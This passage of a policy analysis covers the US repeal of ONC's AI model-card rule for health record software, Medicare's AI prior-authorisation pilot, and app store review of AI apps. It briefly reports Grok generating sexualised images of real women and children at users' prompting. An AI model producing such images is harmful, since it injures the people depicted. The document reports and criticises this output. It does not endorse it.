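| The vendor calls another company's language model | The vendor | The vendor |
| The hospital fine-tunes the vendor's model | The vendor for the original model, but doubtful for the changes | The vendor for the original model, but doubtful for the changes |
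| The hospital buys a model from an outside firm | Nobody | Nobody |

The rule worked best when the vendor supplied its own model, because the company filling in the card had also trained the model and knew its data. If some hospitals used the old version and others the new one, the vendor would need accurate information for both. The main uncertainty was timing. A vendor that replaced its model had to update the card "as necessary", but the rule did not specify whether that meant the same day or the next quarter.

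If the vendor then replaced its sepsis model with a remote call to an AI company's large language model, the vendor was clearly responsible under the final rule, which gave the inclusion of another party's language model as an example of a supplied tool. The AI company had no duties under the rule unless it also developed certified software.

The vendor might have had trouble filling in the "Development and inputs" group on the card. It covers which patients the training data included and how well they represented different groups, which an AI company might not disclose. ONC let vendors state that some information was unavailable and that they could not re-create it, but its examples were models from published research, such as a formula for estimating kidney function. Whether a company's trade secrets qualified is unclear. For language models that take only free text as input, ONC also let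 vendors indicate that the training data did not include variables such as race and ethnicity. A sepsis alert uses temperatures and laboratory values, and ONC did not explain whether this allowance would still apply if the vendor first converted those numbers into sentences.

A later change to the language model would have been even harder to handle, because the vendor had a duty to keep the card current but no right under the rule to be told when the AI company updated the model on its servers. ONC's guide tied the duty to update performance results to what the vendor knew, and said that vendors did not have to review other parties' risk management information. A careful vendor would negotiate for advance notice and test the new model itself, but a less careful one could leave the card unchanged and argue that it had not known about the update.

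Suppose instead that the hospital fine-tunes the vendor's sepsis model. Epic designed version 2 to allow this, and all four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues fine-tuned it before switching it on. The vendor still had to provide a card for the model it supplied, but could mark accuracy on local data as unavailable. The hospital could edit the card to describe its own training data and results, but did not have to.

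The results from the four health systems show how much a general card could leave out. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. Epic's own tests at three sites had produced AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, while the independent results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The results probably differed between sites for several reasons, including how ill the patients were and how soon after arrival they developed sepsis. Because every site had fine-tuned the model, Wong and colleagues could not say how well it worked without fine-tuning.

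ONC's guide did not say how much retraining would turn a vendor's model into the hospital's own. If the vendor provides the training tools and helps with the set-up, it seems reasonable to treat the vendor as still supplying the retrained model. If the hospital's data scientists retrain a copy without the vendor's help, the result looks more like a tool the hospital developed itself, and the vendor did not have to provide a card for such tools. Many real cases would fall between these two.

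Suppose the hospital bought a sepsis model from a specialist company and connected it to the record system. The rule required the record system's vendor to supply only the blank card. It required nothing of the specialist company, and the hospital could leave the card empty. The hospital could use the rule's 31 items as a ready-made list of questions and demand answers in its purchase contract, but a hospital with little bargaining power might not get them.

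If a vendor helps to sell an outside model, it can be unclear whether the vendor has supplied it. ONC interpreted "supplied by" to cover tools that a vendor included in its product, and quoted a comment about companies with contracts "specifically covering the enablement and use" of such technologies. A vendor that merely allows a connection has not supplied the tool, but one that bundles the outside model with its software and charges for it almost certainly has. A tool listed in the vendor's online catalogue of compatible apps would be harder to classify, because the vendor has advertised it without clearly taking responsibility for it.

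### What two vendors told the public

Epic and eClinicalWorks both published the required summaries of their risk management. Neither summary names a single predictive tool or gives an accuracy figure. The rule allowed this because the summaries only had to describe each vendor's practices, while the details of individual tools belonged on the cards.

Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025) describes practices as they stood in October 2024. Epic says that clinical experts validate its clinical tools, and that it reviews its own predictive models every three or six months to decide which to improve or withdraw. It also gives hospitals software to test a model on their own data, compare results between groups of patients and watch for changes over time. A hospital could learn from this that Epic expects it to do part of the checking, but not how often Epic has found a serious fault or what level of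 accuracy would lead Epic to withdraw a model. The document also lists processes that Epic "may use" to analyse high-risk tools, which does not commit Epic to using them for any particular tool.

eClinicalWorks' *Summary of Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2024) is more specific about procedure. The company divides predictive tools into clinical and non-clinical ones, and licensed clinicians review those that could affect a patient's care or medical record. For these tools it keeps a log of each hazard, with the risk before and after the company has taken precautions. It tries out new tools with selected healthcare providers before general release. Its security reviews include prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text that a language model reads.

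According to its summary, eClinicalWorks develops its predictive tools under contracts with other software companies, which are not allowed to keep customers' data or use it to train further models. A hospital reading the summary would learn that its patients' data might pass through another company's model, but not which company's. The summary describes contract terms on privacy but does not mention any requirement that suppliers announce changes to their models.

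To address fairness, eClinicalWorks withholds demographic details that a tool does not need and tests for bias when it considers this necessary, while Epic emphasises comparing a model's results across groups. Withholding details such as race does not guarantee equal results, because other information in a patient's record can be closely related to those details. A hospital could therefore ask eClinicalWorks which of its tools it has tested for bias.

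In its summary, eClinicalWorks notes that not all of its AI features count as predictive tools. The company applies the process when it "determines" that a feature meets the definition, as ONC's guidance allowed. A hospital would have to ask the company to find out which features were left out and why.

*Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* suggests that these two were not unusual. The study examined what 35 developers reported about risk analysis, mitigation and governance, and about eight further attributes. It found the reporting inconsistent and often incomplete, with large differences in structure and detail. All 35 developers held certificates stating that they met the requirements.

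Some of that variation was lawful, since ONC had let developers choose how much detail to give. Missing topics are harder to excuse, because certifying bodies had to review the summaries before issuing certificates. The study covered public reporting, which outsiders can inspect, but the model cards were inside customers' software, where only users chosen by the hospital could see them. Whether those users read them became part of the debate over repeal.

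## Why the US repealed its AI disclosure rule in October 2026

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the model cards, which vendors had been supplying for less than a year. The proposal, HTI-5, covered much more than AI. ONC wanted to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise 7 others, Healthcare Dive reported, because it considered many of them redundant or too demanding for vendors. One of the 7 was the decision support criterion, which would lose the 31 source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

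Most people who wrote to ONC about the cards wanted to keep them, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on the final rule. ONC released the rule on October 26, 2026, and published it two days later. It removed 14 criteria and revised 7 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC had significantly scaled back its original plan, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. It did not scale back the part about AI, and the final rule removed both the cards and the risk management duty.

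The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for record vendors, welcomed the final rule on the day of its release and said ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. The association had sent ONC a letter in April 2025 suggesting ways to deregulate, and ONC relied on it for two of its arguments against the cards.

The final rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a November report to Congress from its audit office, GAO. Three of the rule's amendments take effect on January 1, 2027. Nonalgorithmic says the AI requirements end on the December date, which fits ONC's proposal to drop them as soon as a final rule took effect. Vendors will have had to provide the cards for just under two years.

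ONC planned to revise criterion 170.315(b)(11) and keep it in the programme. Under the proposed text, certified software must still let users switch on decision aids, including predictive ones, but those aids need to work with less of the patient's record. The 2024 rule had required support for predictive tools that used any item in a national data standard, even the type of a patient's phone number. The proposal cut this to a shorter list, including medications and allergies, plus clinicians' notes and treatment plans. The cut was sensible, since few predictive models need details such as phone numbers. Under the proposal, a certificate still shows that a hospital can run a sepsis model in its record system, but not that anyone has described the model or analysed its risks.

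### Whether anyone read the cards

Vendors had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards during care. In its proposal, ONC said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one item on a card, and it concluded that it had been wrong to expect the information to be valuable.

The point about clinicians is plausible, because a nurse who receives a sepsis warning has to decide quickly whether to call a doctor, and a description of the training data will rarely help. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but argues, as some of the public comments did, that the cards were really for a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Those teams could read a card before the hospital switched a tool on, and later compare the vendor's description with the tool's performance.

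A safety committee might open a card once, find that nobody had tested the model on patients like its own, and decide not to use it. The card would have been useful, but the software would have recorded only one visit. How often clinicians used the cards was therefore a poor measure of their value.

The lack of public evidence also has an innocent explanation. Outsiders could not see who opened the cards, and hospitals had little reason to publish that information. Vendors were best placed to count how often the cards were opened. In the same proposal, ONC used vendors' annual Real World Testing results for 2024 to show that clinicians relied on a different feature, citing 66 million medications that Epic's customers had reconciled with information from outside their own records. Those results could not cover the cards, which became mandatory in 2025, and the first results that could cover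 them did not exist when ONC wrote the proposal. Even those later results might not have shown whether clinicians used the cards, because vendors chose what to measure.

Defenders of the cards had better evidence that hospitals needed information than that the cards provided it. In a letter opposing the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) described an inquiry it had begun in August 2022 into how healthcare providers deal with racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial decision tools. Many hospitals reported that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built their models, because vendors treated the details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this made the results fairer.

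The inquiry started more than two years before vendors had to supply cards, so these answers may describe the problem the cards were meant to solve, but they do not show whether the cards solved it. According to the letter, providers also told investigators they wanted clear, complete information from vendors. The letter does not give the number of providers or describe any hospital that changed a decision after reading a card.

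The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. CHAI's members probably care more about the subject than the average hospital does, and people can consider a document important without reading it. CHAI's own model cards are more persuasive evidence of demand, because 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, helped put them to use. But a sceptic could argue from the same example that hospitals can get model cards without a federal rule.

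California's answer to the complaint that the cards were hard to use was to improve them. A hospital procurement team comparing two vendors could see a vendor's cards only if the hospital already had the software or the vendor agreed to show them. One possible improvement was for ONC to make vendors publish the cards, as they already published their risk management summaries. Buyers could then have compared sepsis models before choosing one, and researchers could have checked what the cards contained. Vendors would probably have objected that the cards revealed commercial secrets.

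### The savings that did not appear

When ONC adopted the cards, it predicted that hospitals would use them to choose more accurate tools. It estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By December 2025 it had found no published research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI, and concluded that the predicted benefits were not appearing.

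Less than a year was a short time to find evidence for the prediction. For it to come true, a hospital had to read the card, compare the model with an alternative, switch models and treat enough patients for the difference to show. Researchers then had to gather the data and publish a study.

The history of Epic's sepsis model suggests how slow the middle steps can be. In August 2025, nearly three years after the improved version came out, more than 100 organisations had yet to switch. This delay is a reason not to judge the cards by their first eleven months, but it is also some evidence for ONC's view, because those organisations had kept a model with well-known faults through eight months of mandatory cards. A hospital that had not acted on the Michigan study, or had not yet managed to, might not have acted on a card that repeated its findings.

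The California department objected that ONC had offered no evidence beyond pointing out that nobody had published any. The criticism is fair, but it applies almost equally to ONC's original forecast, which was calculated from illustrative examples before any hospital had seen a card. ONC withdrew the requirement before anyone had tested the assumption behind it. A modest study could have compared hospitals whose safety committees used the cards with similar hospitals whose committees did not, and recorded which hospitals tested, adjusted or switched off a predictive tool.

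### Rules for record vendors only

In its letter, the EHR Association had called it "simply unacceptable" to impose strict requirements on certified software but not on the many other technology companies in the field. ONC agreed that the treatment was inconsistent but said it lacked the authority to fix the problem.

This complaint had more substance than the one about clinicians' time. A specialist company could sell a hospital a competing sepsis model without taking on any of the record vendor's duties. That gave vendors some reason to leave supplying models to outside firms, which could weaken the rule over time.

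The California department argued that ONC's standards mattered beyond the companies they bound, because nearly every hospital used certified software. A hospital used to receiving a card from its record vendor could ask a specialist company for one too. The letter gave no examples of this, but it would be a natural use of the rule. The department accused ONC of lowering its standards to match those of the least regulated companies.

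Unequal coverage could also have justified extending the duties to everyone. Vendors had opposed ONC's earlier attempt to make them responsible for outside tools, but their two positions are consistent if they wanted outside companies to be responsible for their own models. ONC had no clear power to require that, so Congress or another agency would have had to do it. The repeal makes the rules more equal, but hospitals will have less information about their record vendor's models and will gain none about other companies' models.

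ONC's plans for the programme may increase the use of outside models. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule*, a short summary, describes a reset of certification around programming interfaces that use FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. In the final rule itself, ONC looks forward to combining FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to other software and data. If ONC succeeds, hospitals will be able to connect their record systems more easily to models on other companies' servers. The 2024 rule reached only models that the record vendor supplied, so the cards might have covered a shrinking share of hospitals' AI even without the repeal.

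### Cost, innovation and the president's orders

ONC also relied on vendors' reports that the AI requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. In the final rule, it adds that lower barriers to certification should bring in more vendors and give healthcare providers more choice. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the government's estimate of the savings, but this figure covers the whole rule, including criteria unrelated to AI, so it does not show how much the cards cost.

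Some of the cost was probably wasted, such as the cost of supporting data that predictive tools do not use. A formal risk management programme is also a greater burden for a small vendor than for Epic. But a careful vendor would test a sepsis model for accuracy before selling it even if no regulator asked, so for that vendor the card mainly added the cost of writing down what it already knew. The requirement was most expensive for vendors that had not done this testing, and their customers had the greatest need for the information.

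The California department complained that ONC had considered the burden on developers but not the extra work for hospitals. Without a standard card, each hospital has to ask the vendor its own questions. Dozens of organisations use the second version of Epic's sepsis model, and answering a separate questionnaire from each could easily take longer than updating one card. Vendors may avoid this by continuing to offer the cards voluntarily. Hospitals that ask for them would then lose little, but those that do not know what to ask may get only marketing material.

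Both sides based their claims about innovation more on theory than on evidence. ONC expected vendors to build more AI tools if they had fewer duties, while California expected doctors and hospitals to adopt more of these tools if they had better reason to trust them. Both effects could be real, but neither the proposal nor the letter measured them.

Requests from the health sector gave ONC some reason to hesitate over the repeal. In *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, Olsen (2026) reported in June that the sector wanted the health department's help to evaluate, adopt and oversee AI tools. Four months later, the department ended the only requirement in its certification programme that gave hospitals a standard set of facts for evaluating those tools. A hospital might prefer practical help to a list of 31 items, so the repeal did not strictly contradict the sector's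 requests. But even with that help, the hospital would still need to know how the vendor had trained and tested its model.

ONC also had a political reason. President Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and instructed agencies to review their actions under it. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the cards more than six months before Biden signed the order, but argued that the cards and the order had similar aims. The California department replied, citing court decisions, that an executive order does not exempt an agency from justifying a change in its rules. If that is right, ONC's other reasons must be enough to justify the repeal.

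### What covers the tools now

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC said in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Many decision aids in record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and Nonalgorithmic argues that the discrimination rule is the only federal protection left for those.

That rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Healthcare providers may not discriminate against patients, and they must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. The duty falls on the hospital, although the vendor usually knows the inputs. Hospitals used to get this information from the card, and after the repeal they have to ask for it.

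Knowing a model's inputs may not be enough to tell whether it discriminates. The California letter describes a 2019 study, published in *Science*, of an algorithm that many US hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's past treatment to estimate medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so their treatment tended to cost less, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A hospital that checked only for race among the inputs could have missed the problem. The discrimination rule also does little for patients when a model is equally bad for everyone. If a sepsis model misses two-thirds of cases in every group, it is dangerous but not obviously discriminatory.

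State law adds some protection. In early 2025 California's attorney general advised that a provider might break state law if it double-books a patient's appointment because an AI system predicts that this "type of person" will not turn up. The University of California, San Francisco had found that a model for predicting missed appointments led to more double-booking of poor and marginalised patients. Here too the hospital or clinic bears the legal risk, so it has a strong reason to find out how its vendor's tools work.

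Hospitals can also write their own requirements into purchase contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they demand the 31 items when they buy a tool and again at every model update. A hospital could go further than the 2024 rule by requiring advance notice of each update, with time to test the new version on its own patients before the vendor switches it on.

A large hospital system with experienced lawyers and its own data scientists could therefore be better informed than it was under the federal rule, but a small hospital with less bargaining power and fewer specialists probably would not be. Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to do their own monitoring of tools and to record how often staff override an alert or reverse a result. These records would help find a faulty model, but only if the hospital has staff to review them.

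### Medicare's pilot checked results instead

While ONC was ending disclosure for AI in record systems, CMS, an agency in the same federal health department, was checking the results of AI companies it had chosen. In January 2026 CMS launched WISeR, a pilot of prior authorisation, in which doctors ask for approval before a procedure to be sure that Medicare will cover it. Six private companies, each in a different state, use AI to help review these requests. The pilot's first year covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators.

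A human clinician must review every denial, but the companies have a financial interest in the outcome. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim, and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also scores each company on the speed and accuracy of its decisions and pays less for a poor score.

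Much of what the public knows about the pilot comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026. EFF released about 1,000 pages of records in September. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced the release of over 800 more pages on October 27, the day after ONC issued its final rule.

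The records show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but many answers were late, and one took 83 days. EFF also found that a low quality score reduced a company's payment by only 5 to 10%, which may be less than the company could earn from denials.

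CMS had noticed many of these problems. In the first three months it sent formal demands for information or corrective action to four of the six companies, according to EFF's list of the released documents. Hanson describes the letters. On February 6 CMS told Genzeon, the company for New Jersey, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter. Three weeks later it wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. It also questioned Virtix about the company's pattern of denials and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, which had missed an extended deadline for its online portal.

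Innovaccer's case shows why results can be more informative than a description of the software. About a month before launch, the company warned CMS that its system was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would automatically approve every request until the system was ready. A model card for the planned software might have been accurate, but the software would not have been making the decisions at first.

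CMS's checks also had limits. Most of the letters concerned delays and missing paperwork. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that CMS's findings against Virtix were about its operations, not the accuracy of its AI. Hanson adds that the letters do not establish whether any patient lost necessary care. EFF had asked for records of accuracy and bias tests. After its September release, it said important questions about the companies' AI remained open.

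The best-known figures on accuracy come from a Washington Post article, not CMS's records. Healthcare Dive reported that EFF's complaint cited the article for the claim that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after human review. If both percentages cover the same requests, reviewers approved more than half of those that had failed the first stage. This suggests that the first stage was a poor guide to the final decision. That approval rate is not a clean error rate for the AI, because a doctor may have added missing documents before the reviewer looked at the case.

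CMS did not publish its letters when it sent them. In June, Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that lawmakers were still asking the agency for information about delays in care. Doctors in Ohio or Washington could have used CMS's findings months before a lawsuit made them available. ONC's rule had the opposite weakness. It gave hospitals documents about predictive tools but did not require anyone to check whether the tools worked.

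CMS's method has a clear advantage for a regulator worried about changes to a model, because the agency can count late answers, denials and successful appeals without knowing which model a company uses. CMS can keep counting if the company swaps its model, fine-tunes it or starts calling one on someone else's servers, and a sudden rise in denials would show that something had changed. CMS would not learn the cause from the counts, but it would know which company to ask.

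ONC could not easily have copied this. CMS oversees the six companies under agreements that set out its powers, controls their pay, and has data on the requests they handle. ONC does not buy record systems and does not routinely see the patient data that pass through them. Results are also harder to judge for a sepsis warning than for a late letter. Someone would have to compare the warnings with the patients who developed sepsis, using a single definition, and the dispute over Epic's figures shows how much the result depends on that definition. CMS would be better placed than ONC to ask for this comparison, because hospitals hold the necessary records and Medicare already adjusts their payments according to the software they use.

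## App store review of AI apps

Apple and Google review AI apps before customers can download them from the App Store or Google Play, and either company can reject an app or remove it later. ONC never required anyone to review a predictive tool before its release. Apple changed its rules on harmful content in June 2026 and again in October.

### What the reviewers receive

Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, a developer submits a finished app with its description, screenshots and notes on any feature that isn't obvious. The developer must keep the app's servers running during the review and, if users need an account, provide a login or a demonstration mode, so that the reviewer can use the app as a customer would. Apple says experts review every app and that it scans each one for malware. Google combines human reviewers with automated checks, and the Android Developers Blog post *Enabling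 safe AI experiences on Google Play* mentions large language models that help flag sexual content and hate speech.

For an AI app, review amounts to a short trial. The reviewer can type some prompts and read the answers, but the developer submits only the interface, since the model usually runs on a server owned by the developer or another company. Apple's guidelines don't require developers to provide a chatbot's training data or test results.

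A few answers are a poor sample of what a model will do. Suppose a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to one in every 1,000 prompts. A reviewer who tries 20 prompts has about a 2% chance of seeing one, but an app that handles a million prompts a day will give about 1,000 forbidden answers in that time.

Both stores base age ratings mostly on a questionnaire that developers fill in themselves, and Apple asks them to answer it honestly. Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers* describes a new question that took effect on November 16, 2026. Developers must declare whether their app includes dating or relationship features, including a virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic content. Apps whose developers answer yes are rated at least 18+. Developers must answer the question for every app by January 12, 2027.

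A developer whose app fails review can correct it and resubmit, or appeal. Apple and Google can also close a developer's account, which removes all of that developer's apps. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of Apple's App Review, who examined the notice Apple sent when it closed the account of a developer of an AI photo app. The notice accused the developer of misleading behaviour without naming an app, a version or a date. Without such details, an appeal is not much use. Shoemaker says that a separate fraud team used to decide whether to close accounts, and that since the middle of 2026 the reviewers have made these decisions without apparent oversight.

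### Apple's and Google's rules on AI

Most app store rules that affect AI apps regulate what the app does or what its developer tells users. They apply to the model only through its output.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the rule binds |
|---|---|---|
| Apple 2.5.2, downloaded code | Not download code that adds or changes features | The app's conduct |
| Apple 2.5.19, changes after approval | Not misrepresent the app in review and then change it | The app's conduct |
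| Apple 4.7, chatbots and mini apps | Filter objectionable material, accept reports and block abusive users | The app's conduct, including the model's output |
| Apple 5.1.2(i), third-party AI | Say where personal data goes and get permission first | Disclosure, and the app's handling of data |
| Apple 1.4.1, health measurements | Disclose the data and methods behind claims of accuracy | Disclosure, and in some cases the model |
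| Google Play, AI-generated content | Prevent forbidden output and let users report it inside the app | The app's conduct, including the model's output |

Apple's rule on downloaded code stops a developer from getting a simple app approved and then turning it into a different one. A remote call to a model returns text or an image, not code, so the rule does not seem to cover it. A model downloaded to the phone is harder to classify, because it consists mainly of numbers but determines how the app behaves. Apple's rule for its Mac store also forbids downloaded "resources" that add functionality or significantly change the app from what reviewers saw, and a new model could easily do either.

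Rule 4.7 covers chatbots and small programs that run inside an app but are not part of the file the developer submits. In the April 2026 text, the developer is responsible for making all of this software comply with Apple's guidelines, whoever wrote it. The developer must also use age restrictions to limit access to anything that exceeds the app's age rating. This resembles ONC's "supplied by" test, because a company that offers another company's model is responsible for it. But the duties concern offensive material and abusive users, so a chatbot that gives wrong but inoffensive answers could satisfy them.

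Apple added the words "third-party AI" to rule 5.1.2(i) in November 2025. According to Cult of Mac, the rule previously covered sharing personal data with third parties in general. Reviewers apply the new wording. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer quotes a notice rejecting an app because it did not explain what data it sent, identify the recipient or ask for permission. A reviewer can check compliance fairly easily by looking for the permission request on the screen. The rule gives users some control over their data but no information about how well the model works.

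Apple's rule on health measurements comes closest to testing a model. Apple will reject an app if it cannot validate the app's accuracy or methods, and it does not allow apps that claim to measure blood pressure or blood oxygen using only the phone's sensors. ONC's model cards carried no such penalty. Apple's rule covers only measurements of the body, however. For other medical apps that might give inaccurate information, Apple says only that it may review them with greater scrutiny.

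Google announced a separate policy on generative AI for Google Play in October 2023, as 9to5Google reported in *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report* (2023). The current policy, Google's *AI-Generated Content*, applies to chatbots that are central to an app and to images and videos made from prompts. Developers must prevent their apps from generating content that Google Play forbids, such as material that exploits children. In guidance on the policy, Google makes developers responsible for ensuring that their apps never generate offensive content, which no developer of a large language model can guarantee.

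Users must be able to report offensive content without leaving the app, and developers should use those reports to improve their filters. This is a sensible way to find faults that a short review would miss. But the policy does not require developers to pass the reports on to Google, so a developer could receive thousands of complaints before Google learns of any.

### BlueMail and the missing filter

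Apple had no rule mentioning third-party AI when it first held up a well-known AI feature. In early 2023 Blix, a small software company, tried to update its email app BlueMail with a tool that used OpenAI's ChatGPT to draft messages from the user's earlier emails and calendar. In March, The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had delayed the update. Apple's reviewers thought the tool could produce content unsuitable for children and saw no filter. They told Blix to add one or raise the app's minimum age from 4 to 17.

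Blix's co-founder, Ben Volach, replied that the app already filtered content and complained that Apple was treating it unfairly. Apple approved the update within days, after Blix assured it that the feature included content moderation.

Apple could not inspect ChatGPT and Blix could not retrain it, so the two companies argued about the parts Blix controlled, the filter and the age rating. This focus was reasonable, but Apple relied largely on Blix's word to settle the matter. A similar app would now face clearer rules. Its developer would need a user's permission before sending their emails to OpenAI, and if the app offered a chatbot, Apple's written rules would require a filter. Apple has also replaced its 17+ rating with ratings of 16+ and 18+.

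### Apps that make fake nude images

Both stores ban "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. Apple prohibits pornography in general. Google Play also bans apps that "claim to undress people", even as a joke, according to 9to5Mac.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), the research arm of the US nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, searched the stores for apps that can "nudify" photos of people. It found 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store (*TTP Report*, 2026). Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps* reports that users had downloaded the apps more than 700 million times and that the apps had earned over $117 million, of which the stores took a share. TTP counted any app that could easily make nudified images, even if it had other uses, so the downloads include many people who never made one.

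The age ratings were easier to judge. Engadget reports that Apple listed some of the apps as suitable for children aged four and up or nine and up. Apple rated one app, DreamFace, 9+, while Google rated it 13+. Reviewers would presumably have noticed a mismatch if they had compared the developers' answers with what the apps could do.

In April, TTP examined the stores' own search and advertising for a second *TTP Report* (Campaign for Accountability, 2026). It found that both stores sometimes directed users to nudify apps, and that their autocomplete suggested further search terms. Android Authority (2026) puts the new counts at 18 apps in Apple's store and 20 on Google Play. Together, the apps had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. Of these 38 apps, 31 had age ratings that made them available to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google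 Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The total is lower than TTP's earlier one, but this does not show that the stores had removed the other apps, because TTP was studying what the stores promoted.

Kraakman's second condition for gatekeeper liability is that the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act. Apple and Google have reputations to protect, but they also earn commission on what these apps sell. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, tried to change those incentives in July. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reported that he sent both companies letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five.

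Chiu relied on a California law that applies to anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids, the creation of fake pornography without the subject's consent. The letters warned of civil penalties and gave the companies 28 days to respond, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article. Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. A law that depends on knowledge suits this situation because it requires a store to act on a warning without requiring it to find every bad app. It may also give stores a reason not to look for bad apps, the problem Arlen identified for employers.

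Apple tightened its written rules at the end of the week before October 19, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026). Apps that carry users' content must now actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including those made with AI. Rule 2.5.19 addresses developers who hide a function during review and reveal it after approval. Apple acknowledged that its rules had long prohibited both. It also reported that in the previous year it had kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These figures measure the amount of enforcement, but judging its effectiveness would also require an estimate of how many bad apps got through.

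### Four hundred apps and sites with a hidden version

In November 2026 WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as ordinary services such as language lessons (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). Under certain conditions the apps loaded a web page where users could turn photographs into explicit images. WIRED traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week.

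Tsai quotes a researcher who analyzed the apps' code. When someone installed one of the apps, it sent a server information including the user's language and where the user had come from. The server's response determined whether the app showed its explicit version. The researcher did not find a complete list of the criteria, but one seemed to be that the user had arrived by clicking an explicit advertisement on a Meta platform.

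Apple gave a slightly different explanation, saying that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had later replaced the content of the websites the apps drew on. Both explanations could be true of different apps, or of one app at different times, but they call for different remedies. If a developer changes the content after approval, Apple can catch the change by repeating the review a month later. If the server chooses a version for each user, a second review may find the same harmless language lessons as the first, so the reviewer would have to install the app as customers did, by clicking on the advertisement.

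Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Google also removed some. The 19 is not comparable with the total of 400, which includes websites and apps in Google's store. Tsai concludes that app review cannot prevent this kind of deception and can only punish it afterwards. That seems right for a reviewer who sees only what the server sends, although quicker detection would still reduce the number of victims and the developer's profit.

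### Grok and the demand for removal

In the first days of January 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X had its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, produce sexualised images of real women and children. On January 9, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to Apple and Google. Wyden's office said they wanted both companies to remove X and the separate Grok app from their app stores until Musk had dealt with the problem.

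The senators pointed out that Apple and Google had acted against apps that raised less serious concerns. Notebookcheck reports that the companies had removed ICEBlock and Red Dot, which carried information about US immigration authorities' activities but no illegal content. The senators asked for written answers by January 23. X had stopped non-paying users from generating images in reply to posts, but paying users still had the tools, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026).

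Eleven months later, both stores still offered Grok. Sherman (2026), a campaign director at the feminist group UltraViolet, attributes this to money in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*. She cites a later TTP investigation that put Apple's and Google's combined revenue from nudify apps at $3.9 billion. This figure is not comparable with the $122 million that TTP reported in April, because she counts Grok as a nudify app, which most of its users would not.

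A better argument for leaving Grok in the stores is that removing it and X would harm many innocent users. Most nudify apps have little other use, but a general chatbot has many lawful uses, and people use X to follow news and run businesses. Removal also would not stop the abuse, since anyone can open X in a web browser. In the introduction to its guidelines, Apple recommends the web to developers who dislike its rules.

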